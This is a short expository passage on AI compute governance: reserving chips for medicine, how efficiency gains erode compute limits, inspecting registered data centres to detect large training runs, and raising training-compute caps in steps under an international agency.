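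Medicine could use only a small part of the compute now going to general AI, so a government might keep 5% of the chips for it and let the rest wear out. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, however, they would cancel this reduction in less than three years. Keeping so few chips would therefore limit the overhang for long only if progress in methods also slowed, which is another reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research.

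Inspection also makes it easier to notice a switch in how chips are used. If the chips are in a few registered buildings, inspectors can ask for the code of each large run, and governments can shut a building down. This could work well against a run that takes eight months, but stopping a two-day run would require inspectors who are already on site or controls in the chips that stop it automatically.

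The sudden jump Bostrom describes also requires the limits to disappear all at once. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could raise the cap in steps when it judged that safe. If a limit of 10²⁴ tripled every six months, it would take a little over three years to reach 10²⁷, and researchers could study the models from each step before allowing the next. This would turn the overhang into gradual progress, but only if the halt ended as planned. If the agreement collapsed, governments and companies could switch every medical data centre to general AI within days.
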